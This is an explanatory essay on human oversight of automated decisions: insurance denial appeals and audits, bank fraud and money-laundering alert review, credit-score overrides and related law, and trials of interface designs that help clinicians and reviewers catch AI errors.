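Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, members appeal 20 of them (0.2%), and 18 of those appeals (90%) succeed. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, we would know only that 18 denials were wrong and 2 were right. The error rate across all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.18%, if the other 9,980 denials were all right, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

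In general, if a is the share of denials that members appeal and r is the share of appeals that succeed:

lowest possible error rate = a × r

highest possible error rate = 1 − a × (1 − r)

The HHS Office of Inspector General has published better figures. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the ones appealed. A companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation. The table applies the two formulas to both reports' figures. The appeal rates for long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation come from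 KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken complaint (alleged) | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

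The reversal rate for nursing facilities is more than twice the rate for inpatient rehabilitation, but the lowest possible error rates are only four percentage points apart. The range of possible error rates is always wide because most people don't appeal. Those who do may have stronger cases, or may just have relatives with the time to help.

The limits in the table also assume that every reversal corrects a mistake. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) explains that an insurer may correctly deny a request based on the information it has, then reverse the denial when the appeal supplies a missing document. Connole's *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (2026) reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, says this happens often and objects that the 2026 report doesn't separate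 paperwork problems from disagreements about medical need.

KFF, a health policy research organization, suggests that insurers may also reverse denials to protect their plans' public quality ratings. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the plan's rating. When few people appeal, reversing those denials may cost the insurer less than upholding them. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. At that rate, the outcome of an appeal is almost no evidence of whether the particular denial was justified. The rate does suggest that UnitedHealth's first review and its appeals process apply very different standards or use different information.

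The inspectors also found that naviHealth handled half of all requests for admission to a nursing facility. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled the requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials that were appealed. These figures are worrying, but they don't show that nH Predict was at fault. They concern admissions, while the Lokken case is about stays that ended too early, and the inspectors' summary does not mention AI.

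Appeals about the end of a stay also differ in that the first reviewer is independent of the insurer. From 2014 to 2016, independent reviewers at all levels of appeal reversed between 10% and 27% of the Medicare Advantage denials they considered. These figures predate UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, so they can't be used to refute the 90% claim, but they show how much a reversal rate depends on who decides the appeal.

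### What a random audit adds

To estimate how many denials are wrong, an auditor has to draw a random sample from all of them, including those that nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) used such a sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked each case against the rules, and doctors examined the medical records where necessary. Care counted as medically necessary only if three doctors agreed.

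Inspectors estimated that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. A simple random sample of 250 denials would give a margin of error of about four percentage points. The inspectors' margin will differ somewhat because they sampled large and small insurers separately and excluded ineligible cases. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen files can therefore narrow the estimate far more than thousands of appeals can.

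The audit also suggests that appeals miss many wrongful denials. In 2018 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed 86,193 of those denials (just under 6%) on appeal. If the 13% error rate from 2019 also applied in 2018, more than half of the wrongful denials were never reversed on appeal.

An audit can also reveal why errors happen. Some insurers had applied stricter criteria than Medicare's, such as requiring an X-ray before a CT scan, or had asked for documents that were already in the file. The inspectors could not always tell whether the stricter criteria broke the rules, because the government's guidance was vague. Among payment denials, 18% were wrong, mostly because staff made mistakes in manual reviews or someone set up the software incorrectly. One setup error may have affected 163 other claims.

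The 2022 report did not compare AI with human reviewers, so its 13% figure can't be used as an error rate for nH Predict. An auditor could estimate that rate by sampling stays that ended close to the predicted date and having doctors judge them without seeing the prediction.

### Rules that require human judgment

Since 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, explained in a 2024 memo that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. A suitably qualified health professional must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. Lokken's coverage ended in 2022, before these rules applied.

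California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. An insurer's software must use the patient's own medical history, not just data about groups.

Other states have followed, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2026). Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from denying, delaying or changing care based solely on AI. Indiana requires a person to check the patient's record before an insurer uses an automated system to reduce a payment on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona's law is stricter and requires clinical staff to "individually review" each prior authorization denial and medical directors to exercise independent judgment.

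An insurer using a system like PxDx could argue that a doctor's signature, however quick, means it did not rely "solely" on software, much as organizations can try to avoid the GDPR with a token reviewer. That argument is much harder to make under a law that requires individual review, though regulators would still need records of what each doctor opened and for how long. Mello and colleagues note that the federal standards don't require insurers to have a process for ensuring compliance.

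State laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, or to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, because federal law takes precedence. Some state laws may cover only newer AI, while others include any automated algorithm. A law limited to newer AI might not cover Cigna's PxDx, which the company describes as simple code-matching.

### Medicare's own pilot

In January 2026 CMS began testing AI-assisted prior authorization in original Medicare, the government-run programme, which had rarely required prior authorization. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model is due to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and electrical nerve stimulators. According to CMS, licensed clinicians decide on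 all recommendations not to pay.

The companies can receive up to 20% of the savings from denied care, or as much as $2,000 for denying an implant that would have cost Medicare $10,000. Even a fully qualified clinician who works for one of these companies may be under pressure to agree with the software. CMS could reduce the pressure by paying a fixed fee per review, or by withholding payment for denials that an independent audit finds wrong.

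EFF sued CMS in March 2026 to obtain records of how the WISeR pilot works. Its complaint alleges that approval rates in Texas are far below the roughly 92% in Medicare Advantage. This is weak evidence of wrongful denials, because WISeR covers only services chosen for their high risk of waste, while the 92% figure covers all services. Mondaq also repeats figures of 62% and 84% from the complaint, but doesn't make clear what each one measures. To judge the clinicians' review, outsiders would need to know how often clinicians reject a denial the software proposes and how many of the remaining denials are wrong.

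### The case for automating approvals

Insurers have reasons to review care, since unnecessary treatment can harm patients and waste money. AHIP cites the inspectors' earlier estimate that Medicare paid $5.7 billion for stays in rehabilitation facilities that were not reasonable and necessary. It also says the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay vary widely.

Automation could make the review faster. According to KFF, the inspectors' 2026 reports found that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. Patients whose requests are approved also have to wait. Mello and colleagues argue that software is well suited to approving clearly allowable requests, since insurers approve most requests. It could also help doctors' offices find missing documents before they apply, which would prevent some of the denials that AHIP attributes to paperwork.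 In a 2024 survey of large insurers that the brief cites, 37% already used AI for prior authorization and 44% for processing claims.

In the brief, Mello and colleagues are much more sceptical about denials. They warn of a "toothless human-in-the-loop", a medical reviewer whose check is too shallow to stop wrongful denials. A reviewer who starts from an AI-written summary may already expect to deny the request. They therefore want insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals. A medical professional would assess complex requests without an AI-selected summary or a recommendation to deny.

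This would give up some of the savings, but perhaps not many. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. If a doctor spent five minutes on each and worked 1,800 hours a year, reviewing them would take:

3,200,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 148 doctors

If doctors spent 20 minutes on each denied request, reviewing them all would take about 590 doctors across Medicare Advantage. The real number would be higher, because doctors would also review requests they went on to approve. Denied payment claims would require even more doctors. Insurers denied 56.2 million claims in 2018, and spending five minutes on each would occupy about 2,600 doctors. Many of those denials concern missing forms or wrong codes, which don't need a doctor's judgment, so an insurer could have doctors review only the denials that depend on medical need.

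## Checking fraud alerts and credit decisions

A bank can work out whether reviewing card fraud alerts is worth the cost more easily than an insurer can for its own reviews, because a stolen payment has a dollar value and the cardholder usually notices it. Money laundering has no victim who reports it to the bank, and a lender never sees how the applicants it refused would have repaid. Reviewers of card fraud can therefore learn more from their mistakes than reviewers of money laundering alerts or credit decisions.

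### From a flagged payment to an outcome

Suppose someone uses her card mostly for groceries in Chicago. At 3 a.m., someone uses it to pay $240 to an online electronics shop from a phone the bank has no record of. The model gives the payment a high fraud score, and the bank's software holds it. An analyst opens the alert and looks at the score, the recent payments, the phone and the delivery address. If the shop is delivering to the cardholder's home, the analyst may release the payment. If someone has just tried two other people's cards from the same phone, the analyst will block the card and contact the cardholder.

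The owner's answer often settles the matter within minutes. It is less reliable when a fraudster has tricked the owner into sending the money, because he may also have coached her to tell the bank that the payment is genuine. An analyst who asks a few more questions may then be the last safeguard.

An analyst can wait much longer to learn whether her decision was right. If she releases a fraudulent payment, the bank finds out when the cardholder disputes it, perhaps weeks later. If she blocks a genuine payment and the customer pays with another card, the bank may never find out. Analysts therefore hear about a larger share of the frauds they miss than of the genuine payments they block, which gives them a reason to become too cautious.

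In the peer-reviewed conference paper *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2018) quote an estimate that only one in five payments declared fraudulent is actually fraudulent. They did not measure this figure themselves, but they tested a new model on 1.852 million payments from a large bank, and it produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system. The one-in-five figure is therefore at best a rough guide to card fraud, and a bank has to measure its own rate.

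### When a review pays for itself

Say that a review costs $5, the average fraud loses $200, and analysts stop 80% of the fraud they see. If p is the share of alerts that are fraud, reviewing them pays when:

p × 0.80 × $200 > $5

p > 5 ÷ 160, or about 3.1%

If one alert in five is fraud, each review would save $32 on average and cost $5. But the bank should apply the test to the alerts it is considering adding or dropping, since a profitable average can include a group that loses money. For example, if 12% of 500 high-scoring alerts and 1% of 500 lower-scoring ones are fraud, the average is 6.5%, well above the break-even point. Yet reviewing the second group costs $2,500 and prevents only $800 of fraud. The break-even share also depends on the amount at stake. It falls to about 0.3% for a $2,000 transfer, so a bank should rank alerts by expected loss and not by score alone.

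The sum leaves out the customers whose genuine payments the bank holds up. Most of them will shrug off a short delay, but some miss a flight or move to another bank. Let the average cost of delaying a genuine payment be $4. Reviewing then beats letting the payment through when:

p × $160 > $5 + (1 − p) × $4

p > 9 ÷ 164, or about 5.5%

The bank could also refuse every flagged payment without review, which saves the analyst's time and stops all the fraud among them. Suppose that wrongly refusing a payment costs $20 on average, and that analysts release every genuine payment they check. Review is then the cheaper choice when its total cost is lower:

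$5 + (1 − p) × $4 + p × $40 < (1 − p) × $20

p < 11 ÷ 56, or about 20%

(The $40 is the 20% of a $200 fraud that analysts miss.) With these invented costs, the bank should let payments through when the chance of fraud is below 5.5%, have analysts check those between 5.5% and 20%, and refuse the rest automatically. Platforms use the same two-threshold arrangement for posts. If the bank counts only its own fraud losses, a wrongful refusal costs it nothing, and automatic refusal looks better than review at any level of risk. The thresholds therefore depend heavily on the cost of a wrongful refusal, which is the hardest number to estimate, and a bank that leaves it out will refuse too many genuine payments.

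### From a money-laundering alert to a report

Banks must also watch accounts for signs of money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), a SWIFT Institute working paper based partly on 63 interviews, describes how most banks do this. Software raises alerts for transactions that match patterns people associate with laundering, and sometimes for those that differ from the customer's usual behaviour. An investigator can close the alert, refer the customer to colleagues who do background checks, or file a suspicious transaction report with the national financial intelligence unit, the government office that passes such reports to the police.

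Her task is harder than the fraud analyst's. One specialist told Redhead that in fraud the customer rings up, but "launderers don't leave a calling card". She also sees only one bank's records, while a careful launderer spreads money over several banks and countries. Privacy law may keep her from seeing accounts at other banks, or even at her own bank's foreign branches. She cannot settle the question by openly asking the customer, because banks are generally forbidden to reveal that they have filed a report.

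The police rarely provide the missing feedback. Financial intelligence units and police forces do not usually trace how they use each report, so a bank investigator can file hundreds without learning which ones helped. She also knows that regulators punish missed suspicions more readily than needless reports. A bank under regulatory pressure may therefore report defensively, and its staff will not learn from the police that they are filing too many reports.

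Content platforms can raise the threshold for human review when the queue gets too long. Banks have less freedom to do this, because the US financial intelligence unit, FinCEN, has fined banks for limiting alerts to the number their existing investigators could handle. Those limits had led the banks to miss activity they should have reported.

The estimates Redhead collected give a rough idea of what happens to 1,000 alerts. Interviewees most often said that investigators dismiss 800 to 900 as neither unusual nor suspicious, and that 20 to 100 lead to a report. The rest look unusual, but not suspicious enough to report. In a 2017 survey by Europol, the EU's police agency, about 10% of reports were likely to be of immediate use to investigators, which would leave 2 to 10 such reports. Former senior police officials interviewed in 2019 put the share at only 1% to 2%, which would leave two at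 most. These figures come from different countries and kinds of report, so combining them gives only an illustration. Reports with no immediate use may also help in later cases.

The share of alerts that lead to a report varies widely between types of banking. In a survey by the consultancy EY, it was 14% in retail banking, 5% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in capital markets. For alerts raised by front-office staff, interviewees estimated that it was 50% to 60%. Staff apply some common sense before they raise an alert, and law enforcement officers said that the resulting reports often contained more useful detail. But cashiers and account managers can only report what they happen to notice, so their higher rate doesn't show that they could replace the software.

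### Where the 90% figure comes from

People in the industry often say that 90% or more of money-laundering alerts are false positives. Columbia SIPA's *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a summary of a white paper on a university website, gives an average of about 90% to 95%. Furst (2017), in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software vendor's blog, attributes the same range to a report by the consultancy PwC. That report is probably *From Source to Surveillance* (September 2010), the oldest of the four sources behind Redhead's table of industry estimates. The other three are from the consultancies EY, Bain and McKinsey.

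The figure is probably about 16 years old, and firms that advise banks on these systems benefit if the problem looks large. But it has some support from people who work with the alerts. Most of Redhead's interviewees said 80% to 90%, and his full range of estimates was about 70% to 95%. Some of them may have been repeating a number they had heard, but it would be surprising if so many compliance officers were badly wrong about their teams' daily work. None of these estimates comes from a regulator's count or a peer-reviewed study, so they support the claim that most alerts are false much better than they support any exact percentage.

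Nearly all UK respondents to PwC's *EMEA AML Survey 2024* (2024) used technology to monitor transactions, but their difficulties still included many false positives and backlogs of alerts.

Banks calculate their "false positive rate" as a share of alerts, so a rate of 90% means that 90% of alerts are false (a precision of 10%), not that the software flags 90% of innocent customers. Fewer than one in 20,000 monitored transactions leads to a report, according to Redhead.

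The investigators also decide which alerts count as false. If they dismiss 900 of 1,000 alerts and are wrong about 3% of those, they have missed 27 real cases, which would be serious for a bank that files only 60 reports. Correcting those mistakes would lower the false positive rate only from 90% to 87.3%. A bank can't use this rate to judge its investigators, because it barely changes even when they miss many real cases.

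Some banks now use machine learning to rank alerts for investigators. A model trained on past decisions learns which alerts investigators dismissed, including those they wrongly dismissed. An LLM that proposes which alerts to close would have the same problem. It could agree with experienced staff 95% of the time and still repeat their mistakes, and the bank would have few confirmed cases to check it against.

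### What a loan officer can change

In lending, software typically compares an applicant's score with a cut-off and approves the loan, refuses it or refers it to a loan officer. The officer usually can't change the model, but she can correct the data it uses. The applicant's recorded income may be out of date, or a credit bureau may have mixed up two people with the same name. Recalculating the score with the right data is the least controversial kind of intervention, because the lender is still applying its own rule.

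She may also be able to change the offer, for example by lending less or asking for a guarantor. Some lenders also let her override the score. Approving someone who scored below the cut-off is called a low-side override, and refusing someone who scored above it is called a high-side override. An officer might make a low-side override for a nurse who has a short credit history but has just signed a permanent contract.

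Lenders can learn from their decisions to approve loans, since within a few years they will know how many of those borrowers repaid, but they learn hardly anything from their refusals. An officer with poor judgment or a prejudice can therefore keep refusing good applicants while her record of approved loans looks excellent.

HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. That is plausible where the loan officer can obtain facts the model lacks. The best test would compare repayment in ambiguous cases with and without an officer's decision.

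*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned about 140,000 car-loan applications to an algorithm or to human underwriters. The algorithm's loans were about 10% more profitable and defaulted less often. The experiment didn't test how well officers do when they accept most of an algorithm's scores and override a few, but its results mean that a lender should ask for evidence before letting officers override freely.

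### The SCHUFA ruling and the duty to give reasons

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of her data and score. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose how it weighted each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. She complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse and then went to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

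In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the law firm Michalsons, the test is whether a lender "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that treating the score only as preparation for the bank's decision would leave a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not have made the decision, and the bank would not have information about how the score was produced.

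As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the German judges' account that a low score leads lenders to refuse credit "in almost all cases". The court set no percentage. A lender wanting to show that it doesn't draw strongly on a score will need records of how often its officers decided differently, and why. Few overrides would count against the lender, but not conclusively, since an officer may have examined each file and agreed with the score for her own reasons. Michalsons notes that the case went back to Wiesbaden, where the court had to decide whether a German exception allows such scoring.

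In February 2025 the Court of Justice added a duty to explain, in a case about the credit scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The court held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how the scoring system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. When a lender uses both a score and human judgment, the official commentary requires the reasons to come from the factors in the score if the applicant failed at that stage, or from what the officer considered if the applicant passed and the officer then refused the application. A lender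 therefore has to record an officer's real reasons for overriding an approval, and auditors can check that record.

This duty helps applicants correct a mistake or improve their chances next time. But Regulation B doesn't give them a right to have a person reconsider the decision, whereas Article 22 often does.

### Lenders who oversee a fair or a biased AI

Officers could also be expected to stop a model from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results, and the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes the design.

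First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. For the lending part, each received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which the experiment tripled. They could then return any amount from 0 to 300 units. For the hiring part, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes.

The researchers used these results to train two AI models for each task. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. (That doesn't guarantee fairness, because income, for example, can partly stand in for gender.)

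The professionals then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. One group had no AI, a second saw grades from the fair model and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told the two groups with AI which kind they had, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The table shows the average amount repaid in the lending part.

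| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking professionals | 225 | 239 | 241 |
| Repaid by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repaid by the applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The professionals did no better with AI than without it, and no better than chance. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were furthest apart, the professionals chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time. Following the generic AI would have roughly doubled the lenders' profit, from 9.8 units to 19.8.

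That comparison probably favors the AI. The researchers trained the models on all 528 applicants and then tested them on the same people. They acknowledge that the models might do less well with new applicants. The professionals had no information that the AI lacked, and banking experience is little help in predicting how strangers will behave in a game. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well loan officers judge real borrowers.

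The study is more informative about discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran it, stresses that professionals were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was fair. Without AI, the full sample slightly favoured women and German applicants, although the bankers in it showed no bias by gender or nationality. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. The generic AI moved choices towards men, and among male professionals it turned a preference for women into a preference for men. It also made everyone less likely to choose Italians, including the Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias without AI.

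People can largely ignore an AI and still absorb its bias. If the AI favours the same group in pair after pair, a small influence on each choice is enough to shift the total. A reviewer who rejects nearly half of its strong recommendations will look independent, but the outcome can still be discriminatory. Override rates are therefore poor evidence that oversight prevents discrimination.

German professionals remained biased against Italians even when they used the fair AI, because they made the final choice and brought their own preferences to it. The professionals' self-reports didn't help identify such effects. Those who said they had relied on the AI were not measurably more likely to have followed it, and users of the generic AI rated it as fair as the others rated theirs.

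In follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants, most put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learn whether their decisions were right. A bank therefore has to test the model for bias before use and also compare its officers' final approvals and refusals across groups of applicants.

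## Designing a review that catches errors

Telling reviewers to be careful doesn't achieve much, since even doctors trained to question AI followed bad advice in the trials described earlier. An organization has more control over the review itself, because it decides when reviewers see the AI's answer, what information comes with it, how many cases they get and what happens when they disagree.

Measures that make reviewers doubt wrong answers can also make them doubt right ones. A measure that helps with a poor model can therefore do harm with a good one, which gives reviewers fewer wrong answers to catch. Suppose a measure lowers the acceptance of right answers by one percentage point. By the earlier calculation, if the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, the measure reduces errors only if it also raises the rejection of wrong answers by more than 19 points. If the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the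 rise has to be more than four points.

### Who judges first

Recording her own answer before seeing the AI's should give a reviewer something to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea with 199 people, comparing ordinary AI advice and explanations with designs that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs, but they gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best.

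Having reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's can also make them reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not make them slower.

A larger trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult a customized version of GPT-4 either before or after writing their own assessment of a case. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% overall and the others 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

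The trial is some evidence for showing the AI's answer first when the AI is good. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so doctors mostly gained by letting it influence them. The trial doesn't show which order protects better against a bad answer.

In the study, doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but judging from the transcripts, it didn't seem to. If the AI repeated a doctor's error, she could mistake that for an independent second opinion. To prevent this, the software should produce and store its answer before it receives the reviewer's.

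Making reviewers commit to a judgment before they see the AI's may reduce accuracy where the AI is clearly more accurate than they are and they have no extra information. It makes more sense where reviewers know things the AI doesn't, or where the law requires their own judgment.

### Advice during a consultation

Some software gives advice while the reviewer is still gathering facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested such an assistant with 13 family doctors in Madrid. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM, using cases chosen to be difficult. In 140 of the 260 consultations, selected at random, the assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the doctors worked alone and could not look anything up.

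Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). The gain for the doctor's first choice alone was 9.2 points (−1.0 to 20.1), which could be due to chance. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

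The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). In the unassisted consultations, the assistant ran in the background, hidden from the doctors. Their first diagnosis still matched its wrong suggestion in 19 of 47 cases (40%), because they had made the same mistake themselves. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the assistant may have caused many copied errors or none. Without the hidden comparison, all 29 matches would have looked like overreliance on the assistant.

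The benefit seemed to depend on difficulty. Assisted doctors did 44 points better on the hardest quarter of cases and about 8 points worse on the easiest. This does not yet justify turning the assistant off for easy cases, because the researchers defined an easy case as one that unassisted doctors usually got right. If those doctors got a case right by luck, it counts as easy and the assisted group looks worse by comparison. The result needs a new test with difficulty ratings set beforehand.

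At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The ban on looking things up probably also made the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a clinic.

### Confidence displays

A designer also has to decide what to show with the AI's answer, such as a signal of how far to trust it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a June 2026 preprint by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of such a signal. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted.

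According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the treatment group saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on standard medical tests beside each recommendation, along with a traffic light for that case. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

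Doctors who saw the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (1.4 to 13.9). Flawed advice had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points in the same team's earlier trial, so the display may prevent a good part of that drop. The comparison is rough because the trials used different doctors and versions of ChatGPT.

Half the recommendations were flawed, as in the earlier trial. If the whole gain came from those, it would shrink to about 0.8 points when only one recommendation in 20 was flawed. Even that gain would disappear if the display also made doctors doubt the other 19 more, lowering their scores on them by just 0.8 points each. The average can't show whether the display caused this extra doubt.

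The traffic light may also detect planted errors better than real ones. Researchers had altered the flawed recommendations, so the three LLMs could recognize mistakes that none of them would have made. When ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, the other models may share it and rate the answer highly. A hospital should therefore test the light on real errors before relying on it. The few extra model calls it needs cost much less than a doctor's time.

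### Explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose the same 20 cases. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

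| Output | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Wrong first answers that radiologists matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong.) Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice the AI's mistakes. They suggest that a list of five diagnoses can seem complete, so that radiologists stop looking for others.

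But the AI's accuracy also differed between the three formats. It was right most often when it showed its reasoning, and its wrong answers came up in partly different cases. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for the AI's accuracy. When they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant, and radiologists with the list (95.8% correct) did about as well as those with the reasoning (94.0%). However, this excluded many of the cases in which the format could have mattered. Giving the same wrong answer as the AI is also an imperfect sign of overreliance, as the Madrid consultations showed.

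The experiment is a good reason to try step-by-step reasoning, but it doesn't show that the reasoning made radiologists better at catching errors. Some explanations don't help people catch them. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

### Source evidence

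A reviewer can also check an answer against its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the LLM's answer, and could then change their own answers.

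Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows how their choices varied with what they thought of the passages.

| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

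All of these doctors had committed to an answer first, yet they usually gave up a correct one when a source seemed to contradict it. However, the sample of wrong AI answers is small, and the researchers didn't vary the passages at random. A doctor who already found the AI convincing may have read a vague passage as support.

Sources are still worth showing. The AI was right on 93% of questions where most raters thought the passages supported its answer and 66% where they didn't, so checking passages helps identify weak answers. The danger is a genuine passage that doesn't apply to the case, such as a guideline for adults when the patient is a child. A designer could ask the reviewer to name the fact in the patient's record that makes the passage relevant, though Chanda and colleagues did not test this.

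### An AI judge for video advertisements

Reviewers outside medicine face the same difficulty. The company Anoki uses AI to generate 15-second video ads from online shops' product pages. The videos sometimes include invented details, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how other AI models, called judges, compare each ad with the product's data and flag problems. Reviewers accept or reject each finding and add any problems the judges missed.

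Five of the company's reviewers checked 120 ads this way and accepted 75% of the product judge's findings. On 120 other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, only 26 of its 56 flags were right, a precision of 0.46. Because the two figures come from different samples, the gap between them doesn't by itself show that the reviewers accepted far too many findings.

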